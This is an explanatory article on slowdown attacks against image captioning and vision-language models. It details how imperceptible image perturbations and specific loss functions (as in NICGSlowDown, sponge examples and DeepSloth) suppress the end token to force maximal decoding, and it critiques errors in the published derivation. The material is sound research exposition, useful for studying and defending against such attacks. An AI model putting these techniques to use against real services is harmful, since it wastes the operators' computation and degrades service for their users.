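# Slowdown attacks on image captioning and encoder-decoder vision models

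## How a captioning network writes a caption and decides to stop

Image captioning means describing a picture briefly in ordinary language. Since about 2015, neural networks have done most of this work, for uses such as image search and software that helps blind people. A captioning network writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. In a slowdown attack, someone alters the image very slightly so that the network produces the end token late or never and keeps computing.

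Captions in MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with human descriptions, average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2, according to *CIDEr-R* (2021). A network trained on them will describe a photo of a dog on a lawn in about ten tokens. If an attacker adds a change to the photo too faint for a person to notice, the network can instead write a caption that has little to do with the dog and keep adding words until it reaches a preset maximum. Chen, Song and colleagues created such images in *NICGSlowDown* (2022), with the maximum set at sixty tokens. Against one network, their attack increased the number of decoding steps by 484%, to nearly six times the original number.

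### Encoder, decoder and end token

A captioning network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into numbers the decoder can use, and it runs once per image. The decoder writes the text, and it runs once for every token. This division comes from machine translation, where one network condensed a sentence in the source language and a second wrote it out in the target language. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues kept the second network and replaced the first with an image-processing network, in a model they first published in 2014 and described in *Show and Tell* (2016).

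At each step the decoder takes in the encoded image and the tokens already written, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One token joins the caption and becomes part of the input to the following step. Researchers call this autoregressive decoding. Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *From Show to Tell*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole caption as a product over its steps, with X for the encoded image:

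P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

The vocabulary also includes two entries that are not words. The start token is the decoder's input at the first step, when there is no earlier word. The end token, usually abbreviated EOS for "end of sequence", stops the decoder when it appears. The standard design has no separate component that checks whether the caption is complete. Every human caption in the training data has an end token after its last word, and the network learns to predict that token the same way it learns to predict "dog" or "grass", from the image and the words before it.

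Programmers also set a length cap, a maximum number of tokens at which generation stops even without an end token. Caption lengths are hard to predict, so a tight cap would cut off legitimate captions. In Chen and colleagues' examples from MS COCO, one image has the two-word caption "cheerleaders perform" and another has a caption of 37 words, while two people who described the same truck race used 2 words and 16. Programmers therefore usually set the cap above the length of the longest caption in the training data. Chen and colleagues chose 60 because their longest was 53. Generation almost never reaches such a cap on ordinary images.

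The same paper contains a worked example with the probabilities at each of six steps. The table below attaches illustrative words to those numbers.

| Step | Caption so far | Token chosen | Its probability | Probability of the end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start token only) | a | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 2 | a | brown | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 3 | a brown | dog | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 4 | a brown dog | runs | 0.68 | 0.00 |
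| 5 | a brown dog runs | outside | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 6 | a brown dog runs outside | end token | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For the first four steps, the end token has a probability near zero, since hardly any human caption stops after "a brown". At step 5, the text so far could be a complete sentence, and the end token has a probability of 0.09. After one more word, that probability rises to 0.91 and the decoder stops, having run six times to produce five words. The probability of the whole caption is the product of the six chosen tokens' probabilities, about 0.22.

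### From scores to a choice of token

The decoder's raw output is a list of scores, one per token, which can be any positive or negative number. These are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so only differences between logits matter here. At step 5 in the table, "outside" is 8.6 times as probable as the end token, a logit gap of about 2.1. At step 6, no other token can have a probability above 0.09, so the end token's logit is at least 2.3 higher than any other. An attacker who wants the caption to continue there has to change the image enough to close that gap.

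The decoding method is the rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) defines it as a loop that runs until the end token is the most probable or the decoder reaches the maximum number of steps. An end-token probability of 0.09 therefore doesn't stop the caption, and neither would 0.45 if some word had 0.46. Greedy decoding takes little computation, but a poor early choice stays in the caption and affects everything after it.

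Beam search reduces that problem by tracking several partial captions at once. With a beam of size k, the decoder extends each of its k best candidates at every step, then keeps the k best results. Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20 and found that greedy decoding lowered their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, by about 2 points. When they later tried more sizes for a captioning competition, they were surprised to find that a beam of only 3 worked best. Beam search also changes when the decoder stops. As Wiher and colleagues define it, the search continues until all k candidates have ended or the cap cuts them off, so a single unfinished candidate is enough to keep the decoder running.

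A third option is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling from the full vocabulary tends to produce incoherent text, because thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have substantial probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, rescales the probabilities within that set, and draws from it. With a threshold of 0.85, "outside" is not enough by itself at step 5, where its probability is 0.77. If the end token is the next most probable, it enters the set, and the caption has a chance of 0.09/0.86, or about 10%, of ending there. At step 6 the end token reaches the threshold by itself, so the caption is certain to stop. Captioning networks have mostly used greedy decoding or beam search,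 which suit tasks where the input largely fixes the output. Random sampling better suits open-ended writing.

### Captioning networks from 2015 to 2021

Captioning networks of these years typically used a convolutional network as the encoder and a recurrent network as the decoder. The convolutional network passes small filters over an image to pick out edges, textures and eventually objects. The recurrent network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it with each new word. Most designs used a type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new input to admit and how much to pass on.

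Vinyals and colleagues fed the image to the LSTM once, before the start token. After that, the hidden state held whatever the decoder retained about the image, along with information about the words already written. They also tried supplying the image again at every step, but got worse results. The network was tiny by current standards; the version that Stefanini and colleagues trained for comparison had 13.6 million parameters.

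*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced attention to captioning. Its encoder represented the image as a 14 by 14 grid of locations, each with 512 numbers, instead of a single summary. For each word, the decoder gave the 196 locations weights that added up to one and used the weighted average as its image input. It computed the weights from its previous hidden state, which depends on the words written so far, so an early change in the caption can alter both the later wording and which parts of the image the decoder uses. Later networks replaced the grid with regions from an object detector and often stacked two LSTM layers, one for attention and one for language. The four networks in the 2022 attack were of this general type, with a convolutional encoder and a recurrent or LSTM decoder with attention.

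Transformer captioners gradually replaced recurrent ones. For each new token, a transformer decoder uses self-attention to draw directly on all the earlier tokens and a second attention step to draw on the encoded image, rather than carrying forward a hidden state of fixed size. The first captioner without any convolution appeared in 2021, with a transformer encoding the image too. These models kept the same stopping rule as the recurrent ones. The exceptions are non-autoregressive captioners, which predict all the words in parallel, sometimes over several rounds of refinement. Their running time should depend much less on when an end token appears, but they remain uncommon.

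Today's vision-language models (VLMs) grew out of captioning but take a written request along with the image. Most of those with published designs join a vision encoder to a large language model already trained on text. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, a small connecting module converts the encoder's output into image tokens, which the language model processes the same way it processes the words of the request. Developers then train the combined model further on examples of requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The model still writes one token at a time and stops at an end token or a cap. Unlike captions, its answers have no typical length, since a request may call for anything from a yes or no to a page of description, so the cap has to allow for a full page.

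### What each token costs

A simple formula describes the running time of all these autoregressive systems:

T = a + bN

Here a is the fixed amount for processing the input, b is the amount each run of the decoder adds, and N is the number of tokens written. For VLMs, the survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the fixed part into image encoding and "prefill", a single parallel pass over all the image and text tokens of the input. These slowdown attacks raise N without changing a or b.

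Running time therefore grows by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens. If decoding takes a share s = bN/(a + bN) of the running time on the clean image, then raising N by r percent raises T by s × r percent. The results of Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of s. In the case where the number of decoder runs rose by 484%, running time rose by 199% on an ordinary processor (CPU) and by 290% on a graphics processor (GPU). If the formula holds, decoding took about 41% of the clean running time on the CPU and 60% on the GPU, and the rest was fixed time that the attack could not increase.

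In large models, decoding accounts for most of the work, because the model reads its whole input in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it writes. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of VLMs on small devices, found that an extra output token uses at least ten times the resources of an extra input token. Measurements on a text-only language model in *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) suggest an even wider gap, with each token taking about 26 milliseconds to write and 0.32 to read, a ratio of roughly 80.

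For a recurrent captioner b really is constant, because the hidden state and the 196 image locations are no larger at step 60 than at step 6. Self-attention makes it grow. Each new token has to draw on all the earlier ones, and although the model stores its intermediate results for them (the key-value cache) so as not to recompute them, it must load that store from memory every time. With the cache in place the cost of a token rises linearly with the length of the sequence, as *SweetSpot* (2026) explains. Write c for the extra time per token of context and m for the length of the input. Step t then costs b + c(m + t − 1), and adding up N steps gives

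T = a + bN + cmN + cN(N − 1)/2

The last term is quadratic, so a runaway answer takes somewhat longer than its length alone would suggest. The extra time depends on c, which is small; *Small Talk, Big Impact* fits it at about 0.33 microseconds. With an input of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the linear term comes to 26 seconds and the two attention terms together to about half a second. T = a + bN is therefore a good approximation at these lengths, and it starts to fail only when the context reaches tens of thousands of tokens.

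### The vocabulary of adversarial attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network misbehave. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, and researchers usually measure it with either the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it limits the change over the whole image but allows a few pixels to change a lot if the others hardly change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel may change, but none by much. The 2022 attack used an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight brightness steps out of 255.

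In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate, for each pixel, which direction of change would lower the logit of the end token. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and typically has to work from the network's responses to chosen images. The attacker can also try transfer, which means making an adversarial image on one network and using it on another that they cannot inspect. This sometimes works between captioning networks, at least for attacks that change the words. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that images made to force false captions from Show and Tell also fooled two other captioning networks, one of them with attention.

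## From wrong captions to wasted computation, 2017 to 2021

### Steering the whole sentence

Those false captions came from Show-and-Fool, a method for making a captioning network write a sentence of the attacker's choosing. Hongge Chen and colleagues (a different Chen, Simin, led the 2022 slowdown attack) aimed it at Show and Tell, with the image classifier Inception-v3 as the encoder. For an image I, they searched for the perturbation δ that minimizes

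c × loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

The second term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation, which keeps the change small. The constant c balances this term against the loss, which measures how far the network is from writing the target caption. At each position in that caption, the loss subtracts the target word's logit from the highest logit among all other words. Once the target word leads by a fixed margin, that position stops contributing, and the search concentrates on the remaining positions. The attacker needs white-box access because the search traces each logit back through the decoder and encoder to the pixels. A thousand rounds of adjustment took about 38 seconds per image on one graphics card.

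A captioning network can only write the kind of sentence it learned in training, so Show-and-Fool used captions that the network had already produced for other photos as its targets. In one example, it made the network caption a photo of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The attack succeeded on 95.8% of 1,000 photos from MS COCO, and most of the failures came close. Success required an exact match, so the decoder had to produce the end token exactly where the target caption ended. Show-and-Fool therefore already controlled caption length, though only as a by-product of controlling the words.

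A looser version of the attack required only that the caption contain certain keywords, in any order. It succeeded in 96% to 97.5% of cases with one to three keywords. The attacker doesn't know in advance which words will surround the keywords, and the decoder's logits depend on those words. The attack therefore recaptioned the altered image every five rounds and used the latest caption as the decoder's input.

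Attacking the encoder alone worked much less well. Hongge Chen and colleagues used two standard attacks on image classifiers to change the label that Inception-v3 gave an image. Both succeeded every time. But when the decoder captioned the altered images, only 34.5% of captions with one attack and 22.4% with the other contained a word related to the new label, even though the perturbations were larger.

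Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, attributed this to the decoder's input. The decoder receives features, the output of a hidden layer, rather than the classifier's label. They therefore attacked the features directly, training a small network to generate a perturbation that gives one image nearly the same features as another, measured by squared distance. If the features match, the decoder should write the second image's caption for the first, and the attacker needs to know nothing about the decoder.

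At the largest perturbation tested, roughly two thirds of the altered images got exactly the target image's caption; at the smallest, about a third did. (For Show and Tell, the paper gives 64.1% in one table and 66.7% in the text; the second figure also appears as the result for Show, Attend and Tell.) Show-and-Fool reached 95.8% with perturbations about a third the size of the largest ones here, measured by L2 norm, so access to the decoder clearly helps. Still, this is a strong result for an attack that ignores the decoder. Show, Attend and Tell was slightly easier to fool than Show and Tell, and Aafaq and colleagues suggest that this is because its decoder receives the image features at every step instead of only at the start.

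None of these false captions took much extra computation, because the targets were ordinary captions. The decoder ran about as many times to describe a teddy bear that wasn't there as it would have to describe the stop sign.

### Same-sized inputs with different costs

Security researchers distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, which make its output wrong, from attacks on its availability, which make it slow or unusable. Until 2020, research on adversarial inputs was almost entirely about integrity. A familiar availability attack floods a server with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), points out that an attack on a neural network's computing time instead uses a single request of ordinary size that causes an unusual amount of work, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop it.

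This is only possible if inputs of the same size can require different amounts of computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found two sources of such differences. The first is the number of input tokens, since rare or misspelled words break into more tokens than common words do. "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters, becomes four tokens, or seven with one typing error. The second is the length of the output, which can vary because a translation model stops when it generates an end token, as a captioning network does.

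The other source is sparsity. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some specialized chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros therefore makes these chips use more energy.

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that are slow or energy-intensive to process. It starts with a pool of random sentences, measures the time or energy each one takes, and keeps the top tenth. It then joins the left part of one kept sentence to the right part of another, makes random changes, and repeats. An attacker can run this search by measuring only response time. The sentences don't have to make sense, and a person would notice most of them at once.

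Language models were very vulnerable, with increases in time and energy of up to about 30 times. With inputs of 15 characters, an English-to-German translator took 24 times as long and used 28 times as much energy on the worst sentences as on natural ones. A similar English-to-French translator slowed down only about fourfold. The researchers attribute the increases to more input tokens, longer outputs, and the way these two effects multiply. Longer output doesn't explain every slowdown, because RoBERTa, which analyses text without writing any, took up to 20 times as long on a pronoun-resolution task, though only 1.3 times as long on two other tasks.

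They also tried the attack on Microsoft's Azure translation service, whose internals they could not see. With inputs of 50 characters, response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. That factor is a maximum, measured on a live service that seemed to be caching earlier answers, so it is a poor guide to the typical slowdown. The long translations are more informative because they show that a short input can make the decoder run for a very long time.

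By contrast, the best attacks on image classifiers raised energy use by only 1% to 3% on a simulated chip designed to exploit sparsity, and the difference was too small to measure reliably on real graphics processors. An image classifier rescales every image to the same size, passes it through the same layers and returns one label, so an attacker can change only the sparsity. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have concluded from these results that images were a poor way to waste a network's computation.

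### Networks that skip layers or exit early

Some image classifiers do vary their computation, because engineers have designed them to spend less on easy images. SkipNet, for example, decides layer by layer whether to run. Pan, Zheng and colleagues, in *GradAuto* (2022), write the rule as

output = g × F(x) + (1 − g) × x

where x is what enters the layer and F(x) is the result of the layer's computation. The gate g is 1 if a score computed from the input reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With g = 0 the input passes through unchanged and the network saves the work of computing F(x). What varies with the image is the number of layers that run, so an attacker can try to push every gate's score over its threshold.

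*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) did this with small changes to the image, using the network's intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy an input would consume. The attack restored up to 100% of the computation that such networks save. According to Pan and colleagues, it restored more than 84% for SkipNet on one set of images and 81% on another.

These percentages make the slowdown seem larger than it is. An attacker can at most force the full network to run, which doubles the computation if the network normally skips half of it.

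Multi-exit networks save computation in another way. They have extra classifiers at intermediate layers, and as soon as one of these is confident enough in its answer, the network returns that answer and stops. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) presented DeepSloth, an attack on these networks.

The researchers first checked whether ordinary attacks, which cause wrong labels, also slow the network down. They measured how well a network uses its early exits with a score called efficacy, which is near 1 if most images exit very early and 0 if none do. On one network, a standard attack adapted to multiple exits cut accuracy from 89% to 10% but raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. The network had become confident in the wrong answers and stopped sooner than before, so an attacker who wants to waste computation has to design the attack specifically to do that.

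DeepSloth makes every exit as unsure as possible by pushing each classifier towards giving all labels equal probability, so that none reaches the confidence needed to stop. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the same as in the later captioning attack, efficacy on that network fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Accuracy also fell, to 13%, but the attack can work without this drop. When Hong and colleagues tilted the target probabilities slightly towards the correct label, accuracy stayed at 81% and efficacy was still only 0.02, meaning the network did nearly all the computation that early exits were supposed to save.

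Such an attack may not be worth the attacker's effort, because computing a perturbation takes several forward and backward passes through the network, which can easily use more computation than the victim loses. Hong and colleagues found that the attacker does better when the network is split between a small device and a cloud server, and the device sends an image to the server only when its own prediction has low confidence. The attack raised the share of images sent from 5% to 96% on one dataset and from 67% to nearly 100% on another. The average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds on both, from 0.5 on the first and 7.4 on the second. The researchers estimated that the victim lost 1.5 to 5 times as much time as the attacker spent. A single perturbation reused for all images would take even less computation, but it lowered the network's efficacy by only 3% to 21%.

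Images perturbed to attack a multi-exit network also reduced the computational savings of SkipNet, a different type of network with no early exits, from about 50% to about 32%.

### Cost that follows the output

Three of ILFO's four authors, Mirazul Haque, Cong Liu and Wei Yang, later worked with Simin Chen and colleagues on the 2022 captioning attack. Between these two attacks, members of the captioning team published TransSlowDown (2021), an attack on machine translation whose idea they developed further in *NMTSloth* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022). TransSlowDown is based on the observation that the amount of computation a translation model uses depends on the length of its output, not its input.

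The formula T = a + bN also applies to translation models. The length of the source sentence mainly affects a, while the decoder's choices determine N. Sponge examples raised both by packing more tokens into the input and causing longer translations. But an attacker can raise N alone, leaving the input almost unchanged. Computation can also grow much more than in a network that skips layers, because only the cap on output length limits N.

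This separation matters even more for captioning than for translation. A translator's input can become longer or break into more tokens, but a captioning network usually works from images of one fixed size. On the input side, that leaves only sparsity to attack, which had yielded 1% to 3%. The network's output is a sentence whose length varies from image to image, so the computation for generating it varies as in a translator, while the computation for processing the image stays constant as in an image classifier.

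Images also suit an attacker better than sentences do. Text is made of discrete characters, so someone attacking a translation model has to swap or insert whole characters, which a reader may notice. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and Show-and-Fool had shown how to calculate which changes will move a particular logit many words into the caption.

Show-and-Fool's goal was unsuited to a slowdown attack. An attacker could try a sixty-word target caption, but the method depends on choosing sentences that the network can write, and a network trained on captions of about ten words offers few sixty-word examples to choose from. A slowdown attack can work with any caption, as long as the end token stays less probable than some other token at each step.

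## How the 2022 NICGSlowDown attack works

NICGSlowDown, whose first letters stand for "neural image caption generation", searches for an image on which the decoder runs as many times as possible. Chen and colleagues define the problem as

maximise Loop(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value in x + δ lying between 0 and 1

Here x is the clean image, δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and Loop is the number of decoder calls. The last condition keeps the result a valid image by limiting pixel values to the range from black to white.

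Loop is a whole number, so almost every small change to the image leaves it the same, and the rest make it jump, for example from six to nine. Between jumps, its gradient, which lists how much Loop changes as each pixel value rises slightly, is zero, and the attacker cannot use it to choose a change. Chen and colleagues therefore replace Loop with quantities that vary smoothly, the logits of the end token and of the words in the current caption. They also replace the budget with a penalty on large perturbations. The attack then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that lowers the total of the logit term and the penalty.

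### Keeping pixel values valid

Gradient descent can push pixel values below 0 or above 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner compared three remedies for this in attacks on image classifiers. The first is to clip the values after every step, but this works poorly with search methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. The second is to clip the values only inside the loss function. Values can then get stuck, because once a value has risen well above 1, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image and its gradient is zero.

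Chen and colleagues use the remaining remedy, which replaces each pixel value with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh is an S-shaped function whose values stay between −1 and 1, so the search can adjust w freely and the right-hand side will still be between 0 and 1.

The substitution makes very dark and very bright pixels slow to change. A small change in w changes a pixel value v by 2v(1 − v) times as much, a factor of 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 for a value of 0.99. For a value of exactly 0 or 1, the starting w would be infinite. Carlini and Wagner stretch the scale slightly to avoid this, and they also round their images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file before counting an attack as successful. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm includes neither step.

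### Lowering the end token's logit

At step i, the decoder gives each token k a logit lᵢ(k) and, after softmax, a probability pᵢ(k). For a caption of n tokens, including the end token, the end-token loss is

L_eos = (1/n) Σᵢ [ lᵢ(EOS) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) lᵢ(k) ]

The inner sum is the expected logit, which is the average of the tokens' logits weighted by their probabilities. The loss measures how far the end token's logit is above or below that average at each step, then takes the mean over all steps. Like the probabilities, the loss depends only on differences between logits.

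The table shows one step of a hypothetical decoder whose vocabulary has only four tokens, before and after an attack that lowers the end token's logit from 3.0 to 0 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Word 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Word 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
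| End token | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.20 |

Before the attack, the expected logit is 2.55, almost all of it from the end token, and the loss is 3.0 − 2.55 = 0.45. After the attack, the expected logit is 0.24 and the loss is 0 − 0.24 = −0.24. Greedy decoding now writes word 1 and continues instead of stopping.

### Changing the words that come before

On a real caption, the end-token loss can fall a long way without adding any words. In the six-step example from the first section, "a brown dog runs outside", the end token has a probability of 0.09 at step 5 and 0.91 at step 6. Lowering the 0.09 to 0.01 doesn't lengthen the caption, because the decoder would pick "outside" at step 5 anyway. Lowering the 0.91 to 0.6 doesn't either, because the end token remains the most likely token at step 6. The decoder still receives the same five words as input at that step, which make the end token likely, and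 the attack can counter that only by changing the image.

It may be easier to change one of the earlier words. Chen and colleagues give probabilities for several competing tokens at each step of this example. Readers can use these to calculate how far the chosen token's logit is above that of the next-best listed token.

| Step | Chosen token | Its probability | Next-best word's probability | Logit gap |
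|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | brown | 0.86 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 3 | dog | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 4 | runs | 0.68 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 5 | outside | 0.77 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| 6 | end token | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

Replacing "runs" at step 4 requires closing a gap of 1.2, compared with 4.5 for replacing the end token at step 6. A change at step 4 also changes the text the decoder works from at steps 5 and 6. If the new word were "and", for instance, the caption so far would read "a brown dog and", and human captions hardly ever end that way.

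Chen and colleagues call the hold of earlier tokens on later ones output dependency, and they add a second loss to break it:

L_dep = (1/n) Σᵢ [ lᵢ(oᵢ) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) lᵢ(k) ]

This is the end-token loss with oᵢ, the token the decoder currently chooses at step i, in place of the end token. Lowering it weakens every choice in the current caption. It doesn't specify a replacement, so any word that overtakes the current one will do. At the last step the chosen token is the end token, so there the two losses are identical. The attack minimises their weighted sum:

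L_deg = L_eos + λ L_dep

The caption changes during the search, so the attack has to recompute the chosen tokens in every round. Once "and" has replaced "runs", the dependency loss starts to lower the score of "and". A new word could also lead to a shorter caption, and only the end-token loss counteracts this.

The hidden state carries information from earlier steps, so a change at step 2 can affect the token chosen at step 6 even if the tokens at steps 3 to 5 stay the same. Chen and colleagues simplify this dependency by calling caption writing a Markov process, in which each step depends only on the token just before it.

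### The size penalty and the search

The remaining part of the objective is the penalty on perturbation size:

L_per = 0 if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and ‖δ‖ − ε otherwise

The full attack starts from the clean image and repeats these steps for 1,000 rounds:

1. Convert w into an image and subtract the clean image to get δ.
2. Caption the image and compute L_deg.
3. Compute L_per from the size of δ.
4. Add the two as L_deg + λ L_per and calculate the gradient with respect to w.
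5. Change w by a small multiple of the gradient.

After the last round, the attack converts w into an image once more and returns it.

In step 5, the published algorithm adds the gradient to w. This would increase the loss, making the end token more probable and enlarging any perturbation already over budget. But the text describes minimising the loss, and the attack did produce longer captions, so the plus sign is almost certainly an error in the write-up.

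Chen and colleagues also use λ for both the weight of the dependency loss and the weight of the size penalty, which is confusing. They report only one value, 10,000. The text says they tested 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, but the results columns are headed 10, 100 and 1,000, and the attack's main results appear again under 100.

The weight matters because the penalty doesn't enforce the budget. With a weight of 100 and an L-infinity budget of 0.03, a largest pixel change of 0.04 adds 1 to the total. If exceeding the budget by that much lowers L_deg by more than 1, gradient descent will exceed it, and no later step shrinks the perturbation or rejects the image. On three of the four networks, the average largest change was 0.04, about ten brightness steps instead of the permitted eight. PGD, a standard attack that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, stayed at 0.03 because it pulls the image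 back within the budget after every step.

The L-infinity norm poses another difficulty because its gradient affects only the pixel value that has changed most. Reducing that change lets another become the largest, and the search can oscillate between them. Carlini and Wagner met this problem in their own attacks and solved it by penalising every change above a threshold, which they lowered as the search progressed, whereas NICGSlowDown penalises the norm itself.

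Making one image also takes far more computation than the image wastes. Each round runs the decoder up to 60 times, so a full search may need up to 60,000 decoder runs, plus the work of computing gradients. The image causes about 50 extra runs on the victim's system each time it is submitted. An attacker who pays for their own computation might have to submit it more than a thousand times before the victim's extra computation exceeds their own.

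### Testing the derivation

A more familiar way to make the end token less probable is to minimise the average of log pᵢ(EOS), the log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues argue that this is inefficient because softmax has to sum over a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, and that their own loss avoids the softmax. They also claim, in Lemma 1, that their end-token loss converges to the log-likelihood. Neither the efficiency argument nor the lemma is correct as written.

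For the lemma, they compare gradients. At a single step, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image is

∂l(EOS)/∂x − Σₖ p(k) ∂l(k)/∂x

The end-token loss has this gradient only if one treats the probabilities in the expected logit as constants. But those probabilities depend on the logits, which depend on the image, so the full gradient has a further term, −Σₖ l(k) ∂p(k)/∂x, which the proof omits. The last step of the proof relies on the convergence of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average from random samples. That could justify estimating the expected logit from a sample of tokens, but it doesn't justify omitting the further term.

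The omission can reverse the direction of the attack. In the four-token example before the attack, the end token has a logit of 3.0. With the probabilities held constant, the loss increases at a rate of 0.17 as that logit rises, so gradient descent lowers the logit, as intended. With the full gradient, the rate is −0.21, so gradient descent raises the logit, which would make the network more certain to stop.

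This happens because the end-token loss equals log p(EOS) plus the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. Gradient descent on the full loss therefore also pushes the entropy down. When the end token is already much more likely than the others, making it more certain lowers the entropy faster than it raises the log-likelihood. In the four-token example, the reversal occurs when the end token's probability is above about 0.63. Above about 0.78 it occurs whatever the other logits are, so it would affect step 6 of the caption, where the end token has probability 0.91. Software for training neural networks computes the full gradient by default, so a programmer has to set it to hold the probabilities constant.

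That change repairs the lemma, but the log-likelihood is a poor objective for this attack. Its slope with respect to the end token's logit is 1 − p(EOS), which is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.91 and 0.09 over the six steps of the example. Less than 2% of the total falls on step 6, the only step where the end token is the most likely token, and most of the rest falls on steps where its probability is near zero. Carlini and Wagner found something similar with classifiers. Of the seven losses they compared, cross-entropy, which is also built on a log-likelihood, performed worst, and one based on the gap between two logits performed best.

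The two losses also partly work against each other. With the probabilities held constant, lowering the end-token loss raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their probability, so the leading word gains most. At step 5 this widens the lead of "outside" over the next-best word at a rate of 0.71, while the dependency loss narrows it at a rate of 0.29. The lead therefore shrinks only if the dependency loss has a weight above about 2.4. For "a" at step 1, the weight must be above 32. These figures assume that each logit can move independently. In a real network all the logits depend on the same pixels, so the figures show how the losses push on each word's lead but don't predict which word will change first.

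The expected logit weights each token by its probability, so computing it requires a softmax, which sums over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues trace their loss to noise contrastive estimation, a training method that does avoid this sum. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that the method avoids it by training a binary classifier. Following this idea, Chen and colleagues first reduce the decoder's output to two options, the end token and everything else, and score the second by adding up all the other logits. In the four-token example that sum is 0.8, which changes the end token's probability from 0.83 to 0.90. Preserving the probability would require a score of 1.38, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. The two-option version doesn't appear in the final loss.

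Approximating the expectation also saves computation. *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) uses a small sample of tokens to approximate a similar average over the vocabulary, which appears in the gradient during training. The captioning attack would gain little from this. Its vocabularies had 2,633 and 11,569 tokens, and the decoder has to compute every logit anyway to find the most probable token. Turning those logits into probabilities adds little work.

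### A different loss in the code

The experiments may not have used the published equations. Anonymous notes in Chinese on reproducing the attack, *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]*, quote a program that applies softmax at every step and then adds the end token's probability to that of the chosen word. If the end token is itself the chosen token, the program counts it once. Calling the result sᵢ, the loss is

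(1/n) Σᵢ −log(1 − sᵢ)

At step 5 of the example, s is 0.09 + 0.77 = 0.86 and the loss is 1.97. At step 6, s is 0.91 and the loss is 2.41. These values fall only if probability moves to tokens other than the end token and the current choice.

This loss achieves what the two published losses aim for, without the problems in the derivation. Its slope with respect to the end token's logit is p(EOS), which is close to zero for the first four steps, 0.09 at step 5 and 0.91 at step 6. It also lowers the logit of "outside" at step 5 instead of raising it. It contains no expected logit, so the program can safely use the full gradient. The loss is clearly meant to be minimised, which supports reading the plus sign in the published algorithm as a mistake.

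The quoted program multiplies the size penalty by 100 and has no separate weight for the dependency loss. This matches the column where the main results reappear, which suggests that λ was the weight of the penalty in those tests.

The penalty also differs from the equation. For the L2 norm, the program compares the budget with the sum of squared changes, without taking the square root. If the limit was the reported 40, the true L2 limit was about 6.3, which would explain why the perturbations averaged only 4.64. For the L-infinity norm, the line in the reproduction notes uses the position of the largest change in the list of pixel values instead of its size. A position has no gradient, so this penalty would have no effect on the search, and only the number and size of the steps would limit the perturbation. The notes may have miscopied the line, but the error would be consistent with average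 changes above the budget.

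## What the 2022 experiments showed and left untested

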